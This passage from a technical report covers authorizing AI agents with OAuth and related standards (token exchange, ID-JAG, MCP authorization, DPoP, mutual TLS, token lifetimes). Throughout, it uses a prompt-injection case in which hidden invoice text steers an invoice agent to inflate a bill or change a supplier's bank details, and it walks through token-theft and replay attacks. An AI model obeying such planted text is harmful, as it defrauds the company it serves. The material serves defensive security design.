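*Transaction Tokens* (Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a separate token for this internal traffic. When the bill-entry tool's request arrives, the accounting system's front end exchanges the access token for a transaction token at an internal service. The new token records who started the request, its purpose and its details, such as a draft bill of €4,310 for supplier 1182. According to the IETF's *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (2026), every program that handles the request checks this token,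 and none can change its contents.

If the transaction token leaks through a log file, the thief can't use it as an access token or change the amount to €9,310, and it expires quickly. However, the token records whatever the agent asked for. If hidden text had already led the agent to request €9,400 instead of €940, the token would carry €9,400 to the ledger.

A transaction token works only within one trust domain, a set of systems under common control. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* extends the design to requests that several agents work on inside that domain. Each time one agent hands over to another, the internal service issues a replacement token that updates the details about the agents but keeps the original `sub` and `act` claims.

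### When the service belongs to another company

Suppose the company replaces its accounting system with another supplier's online service, which has its own authorization server at login.books.example. The clerk could approve the agent there in the usual way. But if fifty clerks each did this for twenty such services, there would be 1,000 approvals, and the company's own login service would have no record of them.

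Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, make use of the fact that both sides usually trust the same identity provider, the company's login service, for single sign-on. The grant is known as an ID-JAG. For the invoice agent, it works like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent through the company's login service. The agent receives an ID token, a signed statement of who has signed in.
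2. The agent sends the ID token back to the login service and requests an ID-JAG for login.books.example, with permission to create draft bills.
3. The login service checks that it issued the ID token to this agent and that an administrator's policy allows the request. It returns an ID-JAG, which in the draft's example lasts five minutes.
4. The agent presents the ID-JAG to login.books.example and authenticates as a client there.
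5. That server checks the signature, the expiry time, that it is the intended audience, and that the client_id matches the client presenting the ID-JAG. It finds the clerk's account, applies its own rules and returns an access token.
6. The agent calls the accounting service.

The accounting service's own authorization server issues the access token, so it can refuse the request or grant less than the ID-JAG permits. The server should not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent asks the company's login service for a new ID-JAG, which the company can refuse. The clerk doesn't have to be present if the login service accepts a refresh token it issued in place of the ID token.

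Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for clients that can protect a credential, so an agent running as a script on someone's laptop should use the authorization code grant. They permit an act claim to identify the actor in an ID-JAG, but don't define when to include it or how a server should check the actor's identity. They also warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. If a platform runs fifty agents under one client identifier, the token may identify only the platform to the accounting service.

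The method is a specific version of a general one that *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes for any two domains that use OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues refer agents to the general method when no shared identity provider issues a suitable ID token.

### When to ask the clerk again

The clerk approved the agent once, perhaps in March, and it is still creating bills in December. That is reasonable for routine drafts, but less so if the agent asks to change a supplier's bank account, which the clerk may never have thought about.

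With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the agent can request approval without a browser. It sends the request directly to the authorization server, which notifies the clerk, for example through an app on the clerk's phone. The agent gets the extra access only if the clerk approves.

Kasselman and colleagues require any confirmation the agent itself shows, such as an "Are you sure?" button, to be backed by a grant from the authorization server, because the accounting system can't see who clicked the button and an attacker who controls the agent's server can skip it. They also admit that CIBA fits imperfectly, because the client has to start the process, but the need for approval may only become clear in the middle of a task.

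For the invoice agent, it makes sense to ask again about bank details and unusually large amounts. Asking about every bill would probably do harm, since a clerk who gets forty notifications a day will soon approve them unread. The notification should show the supplier and the new account number from the request itself, because if the model writes the explanation, hidden text in an invoice can influence what the clerk reads.

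### What the Model Context Protocol requires

In MCP, the agent's program contains a client, and each tool sits behind an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 revision, treats the client as an OAuth client and the server as a resource server. If the bill-entry tool is an MCP server, the agent first calls it without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of a document that lists its authorization servers. Ideally, the reply also lists the scopes the agent needs. The agent then follows the authorization code steps above.

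The main requirements are these:

| Who | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Use PKCE, and stop if the authorization server doesn't list support for it | Use of stolen or planted codes |
| Client | Identify the MCP server in the resource parameter of both the authorization and token requests | Tokens that work at other services |
| Client | Record which authorization server it chose, and compare this with the iss value in the reply | Sending a code to the wrong server |
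| Client | Never put an access token in a web address | Leaks through logs and browser histories |
| MCP server | Publish which authorization servers it uses | Clients guessing where to get a token |
| MCP server | Reject any token issued for another service | Reuse of a token from elsewhere |
| MCP server | Never pass a client's token to another service | Callers bypassing the tool |

Checking iss defends against mix-up attacks. An agent with many tools uses many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. The attacker tries to get the agent to send it a code issued by an honest server. If the agent compares the iss value in the reply with the issuer it recorded, it detects the mismatch and does not send the code. However, authorization servers currently only "should" include iss, and if a server neither includes it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without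 the check. A future revision is expected to make iss mandatory.

WorkOS (2026), an identity vendor, notes that the resource parameter has been mandatory since June 2025, but that developers still often omit both it and the server's audience check. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes in the July revision, including the iss check, a rule that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them, and clearer guidance on refresh tokens and additional scopes.

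Under the guidance on additional scopes, if the agent's token lacks a required scope, the server replies with that scope, and the client should request a new token with it and all the scopes it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs. But no step removes a scope, so an agent that runs for a year may end up with a token for everything it needed even once. Hidden text can also trigger a request for more scopes. If the text leads the agent to try changing a bank account, the agent may present the clerk with an official-looking request for that permission.

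The larger weakness is that authorization is optional in MCP. The rules above apply to servers that are reached over the web and support authorization. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment instead. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of them.

### Enterprise-managed authorization

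Under the basic Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, each employee approves each server. MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an optional extension, uses the ID-JAG to move this decision to the company's identity provider. Administrators keep a list of approved MCP servers and decide which groups of employees may use them. A clerk who moves from accounts to sales can lose access to the bill-entry tool because their group has changed.

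Anthropic has implemented the extension in its assistant, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise managed auth*, each customer has one trusted issuer of identity assertions, and the authorization server checks an assertion's issuer, signature, audience, client identifier, expiry time and serial number before it returns a token. Once an administrator enables a connection, employees can use it without seeing an approval page.

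This gives the company a central view it lacked before, but the clerk no longer has a chance to notice what the agent can do. If an administrator approves too broad a scope, the approval applies to everyone in the group.

When access is removed at the identity provider, the provider can immediately refuse to issue the next ID-JAG, but the agent may still hold an access token from the other company's server. In the example given by Parecki and colleagues, that token lasts 24 hours. Model Context Protocol also describes the removal as taking effect immediately, without allowing for such a token.

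The extension works only if the identity provider, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) client and the server's authorization server all support it. MCP's developers have set up an interest group to test combinations of the three and report where they fail.

### Whether OAuth is enough

Tabata thinks existing standards will mostly suffice for MCP, much as Kasselman and colleagues think they will for agents in general. Companies have long dealt with offline access, several authorization servers and requests for extra permissions, and agents make these more common without requiring a new authorization model.

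Some critics object that OAuth assumes one approval and one hop. Ngiam, writing for the vendor MintMCP, says that OAuth was designed for a direct relationship between a user and an application, whereas an agent sits between the user and another application. Ngiam doesn't consider this a failure of OAuth, and sees the ID-JAG as the way to bring the company back into the decision. The ID-JAG is built from parts of OAuth, so Ngiam's point is hardly an argument against OAuth.

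The objection about one approval is harder to answer. The clerk's approval in March shows that the agent may create draft bills, but not whether it should create the particular bill it creates on 7 December. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* welcomes the July changes but notes that agent identity, delegation, audit and decisions about individual requests remain outside the MCP specification. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* argues that deciding whether to allow a particular tool call requires policy checks beyond scopes. Both come from companies with products to sell, but they are right about this. A proxy with its own rules, or a clerk who reviews the drafts, can judge an individual bill, which a token can't do.

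The token from the bill-entry tool records the original chain of authorization in the nested act claim that Jones defined in 2020. Prakash's more specific assertion, that token exchange produces a new token with no record of that chain, is therefore wrong as a description of the standard.

But the record has three weaknesses. The authorization server can leave it out, and the accounting system can't base decisions on the earlier actors. The invoice agent also never signs anything to confirm its place in the chain, so the investigator relies entirely on the authorization server having recorded it correctly. That is usually acceptable within one company, where everyone already trusts the server, but it is a real gap across several companies, particularly because the ID-JAG draft doesn't define how to handle actors.

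The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), calls for servers to use the act claim consistently across different kinds of token. Prakash is wrong that OAuth can't record the chain, but finished OAuth standards don't yet give companies a dependable record across several organizations.

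### Tokens that the holder can narrow

The rival design lets whoever holds a token restrict it before passing it on, which researchers call attenuation, without asking an authorization server. The best-known example is the macaroon, from 2014, which uses a keyed hash called HMAC. Anyone with the key can compute the hash, but nobody can recover the key from the hash.

Suppose the accounting system holds a secret key k and gives the invoice agent a macaroon with an identifier and the signature

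s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).

Before calling the bill-entry tool, the agent adds a restriction, such as "draft bill, supplier 1182, at most €4,310". It uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction).

The agent passes the identifier, the restriction and s₁ to the tool, and keeps s₀. The tool can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the first one, because it would need s₀ to produce a valid signature without that restriction. The accounting system recomputes the sequence from k, checks that the final signature matches, and then applies every restriction.

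Compared with token exchange, this saves a request to the authorization server at each step, and the agent can restrict the token to a single bill. However, Prakash notes that checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so any service that can check one can also forge one. That is fine when the accounting system checks its own macaroons, but risky when several companies have to check them.

Newer designs use public keys instead. In Biscuit, each holder adds a signed block to the token, and a service can check the blocks without being able to forge them. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCANs) nest one signed JWT inside another, which, according to Prakash, makes the tokens grow quadratically with the number of steps.

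Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. The token's first block records who authorized the task, the permitted actions, a budget and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that hands over work adds a block with the next agent's name, the purpose and any narrower limits, and signs it with its own key. A service rejects the token if a later block permits more than an earlier one. The last agent can add a block that records the result. An investigator then has a signature from each agent that passed the work on, which the nested act claim does not provide.

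The overhead appears to be small. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, though the protocol's designer devised those attacks.

Attenuation lets an agent pass on a restricted token without contacting the authorization server, so the server can't block the handover or log it. The agent also chooses the restrictions, so an agent that has followed hidden instructions may restrict the token to exactly the €9,400 bill the attacker wanted paid.

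The mail service and the accounting system would have to accept the new format, but business software today generally expects OAuth access tokens. Prakash describes AIP and MCP's use of OAuth as complementary, with OAuth authenticating the connection and AIP authenticating the chain of delegation. A company could use attenuating tokens among its own agents and exchange them for ordinary access tokens when a request goes to an outside service.

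## Binding a token to a key the agent holds

The invoice agent's access tokens now identify the clerk, the agent and the service that should accept them, but a thief who copies one can still use it. Sender-constrained tokens prevent this because the service accepts them only with proof that the sender holds the agent's private key.

OAuth has two finished standards for this, DPoP and mutual TLS. The IETF's WIMSE group is drafting two similar methods for workload identities.

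### How DPoP works

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, also known as RFC 9449, have the client sign a short statement about every request it makes. For the invoice agent, it works like this:

1. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests an access token for the mail service, it attaches a DPoP proof. This is a small JWT that contains the public key and that the agent signs with the private key.
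3. The authorization server checks the proof and computes a SHA-256 hash of the public key, called its thumbprint. It puts the thumbprint in the access token's cnf (confirmation) claim, under the name jkt, and gives the token's type as DPoP in its reply.
4. For each request to the mail service, the agent signs a new proof and sends it along with the access token.

A proof for a request at 09:02 might contain:

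| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | the agent's public key | a key in a standard format |
| htm | the HTTP method | GET |
| htu | the address, without any query after the question mark | https://mail.company.example/messages |
| iat | when the agent made the proof | 1796634120 (09:02 UTC on 7 December 2026) |
| jti | a serial number that no other proof has | a random string |
| ath | a hash of the access token | a SHA-256 hash |

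The proof in step 2 has no ath field because the agent doesn't have an access token yet. If the access token is opaque, the mail service gets the thumbprint from the authorization server by introspection, but it still compares the keys itself.

The authorization server may issue an ordinary bearer token instead, in which case the reply gives the token type as Bearer. An agent that depends on the protection has to discard such a reply. An administrator can also register the agent as a client that always uses DPoP, and the authorization server must then reject any of the agent's token requests that lack a proof.

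### A thief's request, check by check

Before the mail service returns any messages, it checks the access token in the usual way and then checks the proof:

1. The request has only one DPoP header.
2. The header contains a single, well-formed JWT.
3. The JWT has all the required fields.
4. Its type is dpop+jwt, so nobody can substitute a JWT that the agent signed for another purpose.
5. The signature algorithm uses a public and a private key, and the service accepts it.
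6. The signature is valid for the public key in jwk.
7. The jwk field doesn't contain a private key.
8. The htm field matches the request's method.
9. The htu field matches the request's address, ignoring any query.
10. If the service has supplied a nonce (explained below), the proof contains it.
11. The agent made the proof recently, preferably within the last few seconds or minutes.
12. The ath field matches the access token's hash, and the thumbprint of the key in jwk matches the one in the token's cnf claim.

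Suppose the contractor from the earlier example copies the access token out of the debugging log and tries it from home at 09:30. The token is valid until 10:00.

| What the contractor sends | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The token alone, as a bearer token | The service must reject a DPoP token that arrives this way |
| The token and a proof signed with the contractor's own key | Check 12: the thumbprints differ |
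| The token and a proof that contains the agent's public key but that the contractor signed | Check 6: the signature is invalid |
| The token and the agent's 09:02 proof, copied from the same log | Check 11: the proof is too old |

The second attempt comes closest to succeeding, because the contractor can write a proof with the right method, address, time and token hash. Only the key is wrong, so the mail service replies with status 401 and the error invalid_token.

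DPoP also stops a dishonest service from using an agent's token at another service. Suppose an attacker controls the accounting system and forwards the agent's token and proof to the mail service. Restricting the token's audience should prevent this, but Fett and colleagues say that doing so has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. With DPoP, the request fails at check 9 because the proof contains the accounting system's address.

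If the contractor in the last row of the table watched the log live and reused the agent's proof within a few seconds, the proof would pass all twelve checks. The proof doesn't cover the request's query or body, so the contractor could search the mailbox for something else at the same address. A copied proof for creating a bill would also work with a different amount. The service can prevent this by remembering each jti value and refusing a second use, but DPoP doesn't require it, and a service that runs on many machines may have no shared record of past proofs. Logs should therefore leave out proofs as well as tokens.

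A more serious gap is that some services don't support DPoP. Fett and colleagues expect such a service to accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, because under JWT rules it should ignore claims it doesn't recognize. This makes gradual upgrades easy, but it means that a cnf claim in the token doesn't show whether the receiving service checks the binding. A company can test this by sending one of its own bound tokens without a proof. If the service accepts the request, it would also accept one from a thief who had stolen the token.

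### What a server nonce adds

The agent dates each proof using its own clock, so an attacker who controls the agent's server can sign proofs dated in the future. An attacker with control from 09:00 to 09:10 could sign a proof for every minute until 10:00, copy them off the server with the access token, and keep reading the mailbox after losing access to the server. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, away from the bank's audit controls.

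A nonce prevents this. It is an unpredictable value that the mail service supplies and that the agent must include in its proofs:

1. The agent sends a request without a nonce.
2. The mail service refuses it with the error use_dpop_nonce and includes a nonce in the reply.
3. The agent signs a new proof that contains the nonce and tries again.
4. The mail service can include a new nonce in any later reply, and the agent then uses that one.

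The attacker can't sign a proof for 09:45 in advance without knowing the nonce the service will require then. Nonces also help when the two machines' clocks disagree, because the service can put its own time in the nonce. The extra round trip is usually needed only once, since later nonces can arrive with successful replies. But an attacker who still controls the server at 09:45 receives the current nonce like any other client.

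Without nonces, the ath field still limits the damage, because nobody can compute the hash of an access token that doesn't exist yet. The prepared proofs stop working when the access token expires at 10:00. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services that don't use nonces to avoid long-lived access tokens.

### Why refresh tokens need it too

Binding only the access token would be easy to get around. A thief with the refresh token could generate a new key pair, sign a proof with it and request a new access token. The authorization server would put the thumbprint of the thief's key in the cnf claim, and the thief's requests would then pass all twelve checks.

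If the client has no credentials of its own, like an agent that runs as a script on someone's laptop, the authorization server must bind the refresh token to the DPoP key. The script then has to use the same key every time it refreshes. The authorization server can do this even if the mail service accepts only bearer tokens, so at least the refresh token, which lasts longer, is protected.

DPoP does not bind the invoice agent's refresh token to a key because the agent must already authenticate with its client credential to use the token. The agent can therefore change its DPoP key without losing the refresh token, but the token is only as safe as the client credential. If that credential is a static secret stored in the same configuration file as the refresh token, a thief who copies the file can obtain access tokens bound to a key the thief chooses. If it is a workload credential, the thief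 also needs the agent's private key.

### Certificate-bound tokens over mutual TLS

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs part of the handshake, the opening exchange, to prove that it has the certificate's private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses this to bind access tokens to the client's certificate.

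The agent connects to the authorization server with its certificate, and the authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token's cnf claim, under the name x5t#S256. When the agent connects to the mail service, it presents the same certificate. The mail service hashes the certificate and compares the result with the hash in the token.

If the contractor connects with another certificate, the hashes differ and the mail service replies with status 401. The agent's certificate isn't secret, but the contractor can't connect with it because completing the handshake requires the agent's private key. The agent proves it holds that key during the handshake, so the request contains no proof that somebody could copy from a log.

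The mail service only checks that the client presents the same certificate again, so it doesn't have to recognize or trust the issuer. A client without credentials can therefore make its own certificate for this purpose.

Mutual TLS is harder to fit into an existing service. The mail service has to request a certificate during the handshake, before it sees a token, so it can't ask only the clients whose tokens need one. Campbell and colleagues expect many services to require certificates from everyone or to use a separate address for mutual TLS. Many companies also end TLS at a load balancer or other proxy in front of the service. The proxy then has to pass on the certificate's details, and the standard doesn't specify how. If the proxy uses an ordinary header, the mail service must make sure that nobody else can send it that header.

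A token bound to a certificate works only with that certificate, so the agent needs a new access token whenever it renews its certificate. SPIFFE certificates last one hour by default, so a 24-hour access token would be of little use to the agent after the first hour.

### Workload Proof Tokens and HTTP Message Signatures

The WIMSE drafts build on the Workload Identity Token (WIT), which contains the agent's public key in its cnf claim. The methods they define prove which workload is calling, but don't by themselves put a key in an OAuth access token.

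*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes a signed JWT much like a DPoP proof. It contains the recipient's address (aud), an expiry time minutes or seconds away, a serial number and a hash of the WIT. If the request also contains a transaction token, the proof must include that token's hash. When an accounting system's front end calls its ledger program this way, an attacker who has copied only the WIT can't produce a valid proof, because the ledger program checks the proof's signature with the public key in the WIT. The attacker also can't combine a copied proof with a different transaction token, because the hash wouldn't match.

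The August 2026 version moved the Workload Proof Token into the request's Authorization header, which can contain only one credential. OAuth access tokens normally travel in that header too, so a request can't carry both there. The method therefore suits traffic inside a trust domain, but is less suitable for an agent calling a mail service that expects OAuth.

The proof doesn't cover the request's method or body. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that it doesn't protect against an actively malicious proxy, and they forbid software to log raw proofs by default, because someone could replay them.

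*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes a signature that covers much more of the request. The sender signs the method, path, query, WIT and intended recipient, along with a hash of the body if there is one. If a proxy changes a bill in the body from €940 to €9,400, the hash no longer matches and the recipient rejects the request. Neither DPoP nor Workload Proof Tokens would detect that change. The sender leaves the host name unsigned because proxies often rewrite it, and names the recipient in a separate signed field.

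The recipient can also sign its reply, and a client can require this. The signed reply contains the request's nonce, here a random value chosen by the sender, so a proxy can't give the agent an old reply to a different request.

Replay is still possible. In the draft's example, a signature lasts five minutes, and an attacker who resends an unchanged copy of the €940 request within that time could create a second bill for €940. Recipients "should" reject a nonce they have seen before, but they don't have to share their records of used nonces with other machines behind the same address. The draft's security goals, which are intended to support a later formal verification, don't include full protection against replay.

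### Choosing between them

| | DPoP | Mutual TLS | Workload Proof Token | HTTP Message Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy that ends TLS | Works if the service knows the address the agent used | The proxy must pass on the certificate's details | Works, but the proxy can change the body | Works, and the signature exposes changes to the body |
| Replay protection | Short time limit; optional nonces and jti records | No proof in the request to copy | Short expiry; jti records recommended | Short expiry; nonce records recommended |
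| Key to store | One that the agent generates | The certificate's key | The WIT's key, for no longer than the WIT lasts | The WIT's key |
| Server support | Finished standard; the service must check proofs | Finished standard; the service must request certificates | Draft, August 2026 | Draft, October 2026, with two implementations listed |
| Cost per request | One signature by the agent, sometimes an extra round trip | None after the handshake | One signature by the agent; the service checks both the proof and the WIT | The same, plus a hash of any body and perhaps a signed reply |

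Fett and colleagues' example DPoP proof is short, at a little over 500 characters. An agent has to sign a new proof when it retries a failed request, and if a developer forgets this, retries may fail for no obvious reason.

DPoP is probably the best choice for the invoice agent's calls to outside services, because it works through proxies and doesn't require certificates. Mutual TLS makes sense where the company runs both ends and already issues certificates through SPIFFE. Kasselman and colleagues recommend application-layer methods where proxies break the TLS connection. They warn that these methods don't tie a request to the secure connection it arrives on, so services have to guard against replay.

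### Device Bound Session Credentials

The clerk's browser has the same problem as the agent. After the clerk signs in, the login service gives the browser a session cookie, which is a bearer token. A thief who copies the cookie can act as the clerk and perhaps approve a new agent. The keys that protect the invoice agent's tokens don't prevent this.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie the session to a key on the clerk's computer. The browser creates a key pair when the clerk signs in. According to Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, Chrome on Windows protects the key with the computer's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. The website then issues short-lived cookies. When a cookie expires, Chrome proves that it still has the key, and the server issues a new cookie, according to VPN Central's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome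 sessions*. Unlike DPoP, DBSC doesn't require a proof with each request, so a stolen cookie works until it expires, but the thief can't renew it on another machine.

Both the browser and the website have to support DBSC. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, announced its public release in Chrome for Windows in April, with macOS to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows.

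Few other websites seem to use DBSC so far. The security service Report URI has offered it at every login since 1 September, and Helme believes this is one of the first production deployments outside Google (*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, 2026). The hosting company Vercel began a rollout in November (Zorz, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, 2026). DBSC is still a draft standard, and Microsoft's .NET 11 has only experimental support for it (Balliauw, *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, 2026).

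Google has reported measurably fewer successful session hijackings on services that adopted hardware-bound session protection early, according to CyberInsider's *Chrome rolls out hardware bound session protection to combat infostealer malware*, but the article gives no figure.

### How many stolen credentials still work

The identity company Okta analyzed files that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers and released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It counted how many of the sign-in tokens had not yet expired:

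| Provider | Tokens | Not expired |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 |
| Cursor, a coding tool | 32 | 16 |

Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services. It used expiry dates to judge whether the sign-in tokens in the table were still valid, so the counts may include some that a provider had already revoked or tied to a device. Most of the tokens came from people's browsers, not from agents. The counts show that thieves collect bearer credentials in bulk while many are still valid, but they don't measure how many services accept bound tokens. Okta recommends DPoP for access tokens and says it is "early days" for DBSC.

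### Testing it against the four compromises

Key binding works best against a copied token. The contractor with the debugging log can't use the access token, as long as the mail service enforces the binding and the log doesn't also contain a fresh proof.

Binding a token to a key does much less against an attacker who has taken over the agent's server. If the private key is in a file, the attacker can copy it along with the tokens and use them from anywhere. A hardware module prevents the key from being copied, so the attacker can no longer sign once the company disconnects the machine. Kasselman and colleagues suggest hardware storage where it is available but don't require it.

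Even with a hardware key, an attacker may be able to keep some access. They could sign proofs in advance, though nonces prevent this. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker running code in the client can also try to bind new tokens to the attacker's own key pair. On the invoice agent's server, for example, the attacker could authenticate once as the agent, attach a DPoP proof signed with their own key, and get an access token they can use elsewhere with that key until the token expires.

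DPoP doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require the agent to authenticate with the same key it uses for proofs. Mutual TLS does better if the agent uses its certificate both to authenticate and to bind its tokens. The authorization server then binds each new token to the certificate the agent authenticated with, so the attacker can't substitute another.

The proxy described earlier can also hold the key, so that an attacker on the agent's server can't sign anything directly.

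Key binding does not stop a steered agent from making harmful requests, because the agent's own program signs them as usual. If hidden text has led the agent to change the amount of a bill, HTTP Message Signatures would protect the wrong amount from alteration on its way to the ledger.

Key binding can still limit what a steered sub-agent does. The minutes of the IETF meeting in July record a question about how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of holding a key. They can't if the parent doesn't share its key. The sub-agent that reads PDF files then has to get its own token, which needn't include access to the accounting system, or ask the parent to sign its requests. If the parent signs every request it receives, key binding no longer limits the sub-agent.

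If an attacker who breaches a vendor can copy its private key along with the refresh tokens, binding protects none of the vendor's customers. If the key is in a hardware module or a separate signing service, the attacker can't use the copied refresh tokens elsewhere, because the authorization servers require the vendor to authenticate with that key.

An attacker who controls the vendor's running application is harder to stop, because the application must be able to request signatures. The attacker can request them for every customer until the vendor notices. A separate key for each customer helps only if the signing service also restricts which part of the application may use each key. Before buying such an agent, a customer should ask whether a copy of the vendor's token database and its backups would contain anything an attacker could use to sign.

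## Setting token lifetimes and rotating credentials

Key binding doesn't help where a service accepts bearer tokens or an attacker can use the agent's key. In those cases, the damage depends on how long the stolen credential keeps working. A company can shorten that time by issuing shorter-lived credentials, replacing them, or noticing the theft sooner.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen credential. It ends when the credential expires or when the company cuts it off, whichever happens first:

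exposure window = min(remaining validity, time to detect + time to decide + time to cut off)

Suppose the invoice agent's access tokens last 60 minutes and its refresh token lasts 30 days. The company needs six hours to detect a theft and decide what to do. It can then revoke the refresh token immediately, but the mail service checks access tokens without calling the authorization server, so any already issued keep working until they expire.

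A thief who copies only an access token can use it for at most 60 minutes, or 30 minutes on average if the theft happens at a random moment in the token's life. The six hours before anyone reacts make no difference, because the token has expired by then.

A stolen refresh token usually has days left before it expires, so how long a thief can use it depends on how fast the company reacts. During the six hours before the company revokes the token, a thief who can also authenticate as the agent can exchange it for new access tokens. An access token issued just before then works for up to another 60 minutes, so the thief could have access for up to seven hours in total.

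| What the thief has | With 60-minute access tokens | With 5-minute access tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An access token | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| The refresh token, and the company acts after 6 hours | Up to 7 hours | Up to 6 hours 5 minutes |
| The refresh token, and the company acts after 30 minutes | Up to 1 hour 30 minutes | Up to 35 minutes |
| The refresh token, and nobody notices | Up to 30 days and 60 minutes | Up to 30 days and 5 minutes |

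Five-minute access tokens cut the first window by 92% but the second by only 13%. A company that takes six hours to react would probably gain more by reacting faster than by shortening token lifetimes. Once it can react within half an hour, five-minute tokens cut the second window by more than half.

All of this assumes that the attacker steals a token only once. If the debugging log from the earlier example keeps recording whole requests, the contractor can copy a fresh access token every hour and keep access until somebody fixes the log, whatever the token lifetime.

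### Choosing the lifetimes

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST guide for federal agencies and their cloud providers, recommends that access tokens generally last no more than an hour. Agencies can adjust this limit based on their other protections, such as revocation and proof of possession. For refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, the draft recommends extra controls, including compromise detection, rather than a particular lifetime. The public comment period on the draft closed in January 2026.

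Some proposals use much shorter lifetimes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens of about five minutes, so that a revoked agent fails at its next refresh, and notes that the extra refreshes add delay. An agent that works around the clock would need 288 tokens a day for each service, compared with 24 with one-hour tokens. For fifty agents that use two services each, that is 28,800 requests a day, or about one every three seconds, which an authorization server should be able to handle. A more serious problem is that if the server goes down, every agent stops within five minutes instead of an hour.

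An agent can avoid interrupting a task by renewing its access tokens automatically before they expire, as Kasselman and colleagues call for software to do with workload credentials. This matters for long jobs, which South points out may outlast the first access token. Suppose the invoice agent needs three hours to process 400 scanned invoices at the end of the month. It could finish with either a 24-hour token or a one-hour token that it refreshes, but a thief could use a stolen one-hour token for at most an hour.

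A refresh token can expire after a period without use, or at a fixed time after the clerk approves the agent. Hardt and colleagues recommend the first limit and leave its length to the authorization server. It removes tokens that belong to agents somebody switched off and forgot, but it does little against an active thief, because each use restarts the period. The second limit eventually stops the thief, but the clerk then has to approve the agent again every 30 days, and the agent stops if the clerk is on holiday when the token expires.

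A company can also revoke an agent's authority when a specific event occurs, without waiting for an expiry date. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, and a change of model or prompt. If the company replaces the invoice agent's language model, for instance, the agent may behave differently from the one approved in March.

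### Lifetimes in stolen data

Okta's count of stolen sign-in tokens gives an idea of how much token lifetimes matter. When criminals released the files in August, 94% of the Google tokens had not expired, compared with 29% of the Anthropic tokens. The most likely reason is that Google's sessions last longer, though the age of the stolen files would also affect the figures.

These are mainly browser sessions, and some that haven't expired may have been revoked. On the other hand, the criminals gave the files away to attract paying subscribers, and anyone who bought similar data sooner after the theft would probably have found more working tokens in it.

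Okta also looked at JWTs in the files and found that most lasted between a few minutes and an hour. But the malware could also steal the longer-lived refresh tokens used to renew them. Stealing everything on the machine therefore falls under the table's later rows, where short-lived access tokens help least.

### What an agent can do in five minutes

Even a five-minute token lifetime is long enough for an agent making 10 requests a second to make 3,000. At that rate, it makes 36,000 in an hour and 252,000 in seven hours. A clerk using the same system might make 30 in five minutes.

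In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), Parakhin, who works at Okta, argues that companies chose token lifetimes with people in mind. Parakhin measures the risk as an agent's speed multiplied by its token's lifetime, and concludes that an agent that performs more than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time.

A rate limit is the simplest response. If the mail service accepts only one request a second from the invoice agent, a thief can make 300 requests in five minutes instead of 3,000, and the agent may never need a higher rate. The limit slows a thief who is copying 3,000 e-mails, which takes thousands of requests, but it doesn't stop one from changing a supplier's bank account, which takes a single request.

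### Limiting the number of uses

Another answer is a credential that stops working after a fixed number of uses. Parakhin credits the idea to the OpenID Foundation white paper that South edited, and works it out as follows:

1. The authority issues a credential that is good for n operations.
2. Each operation reduces the remaining number by one.
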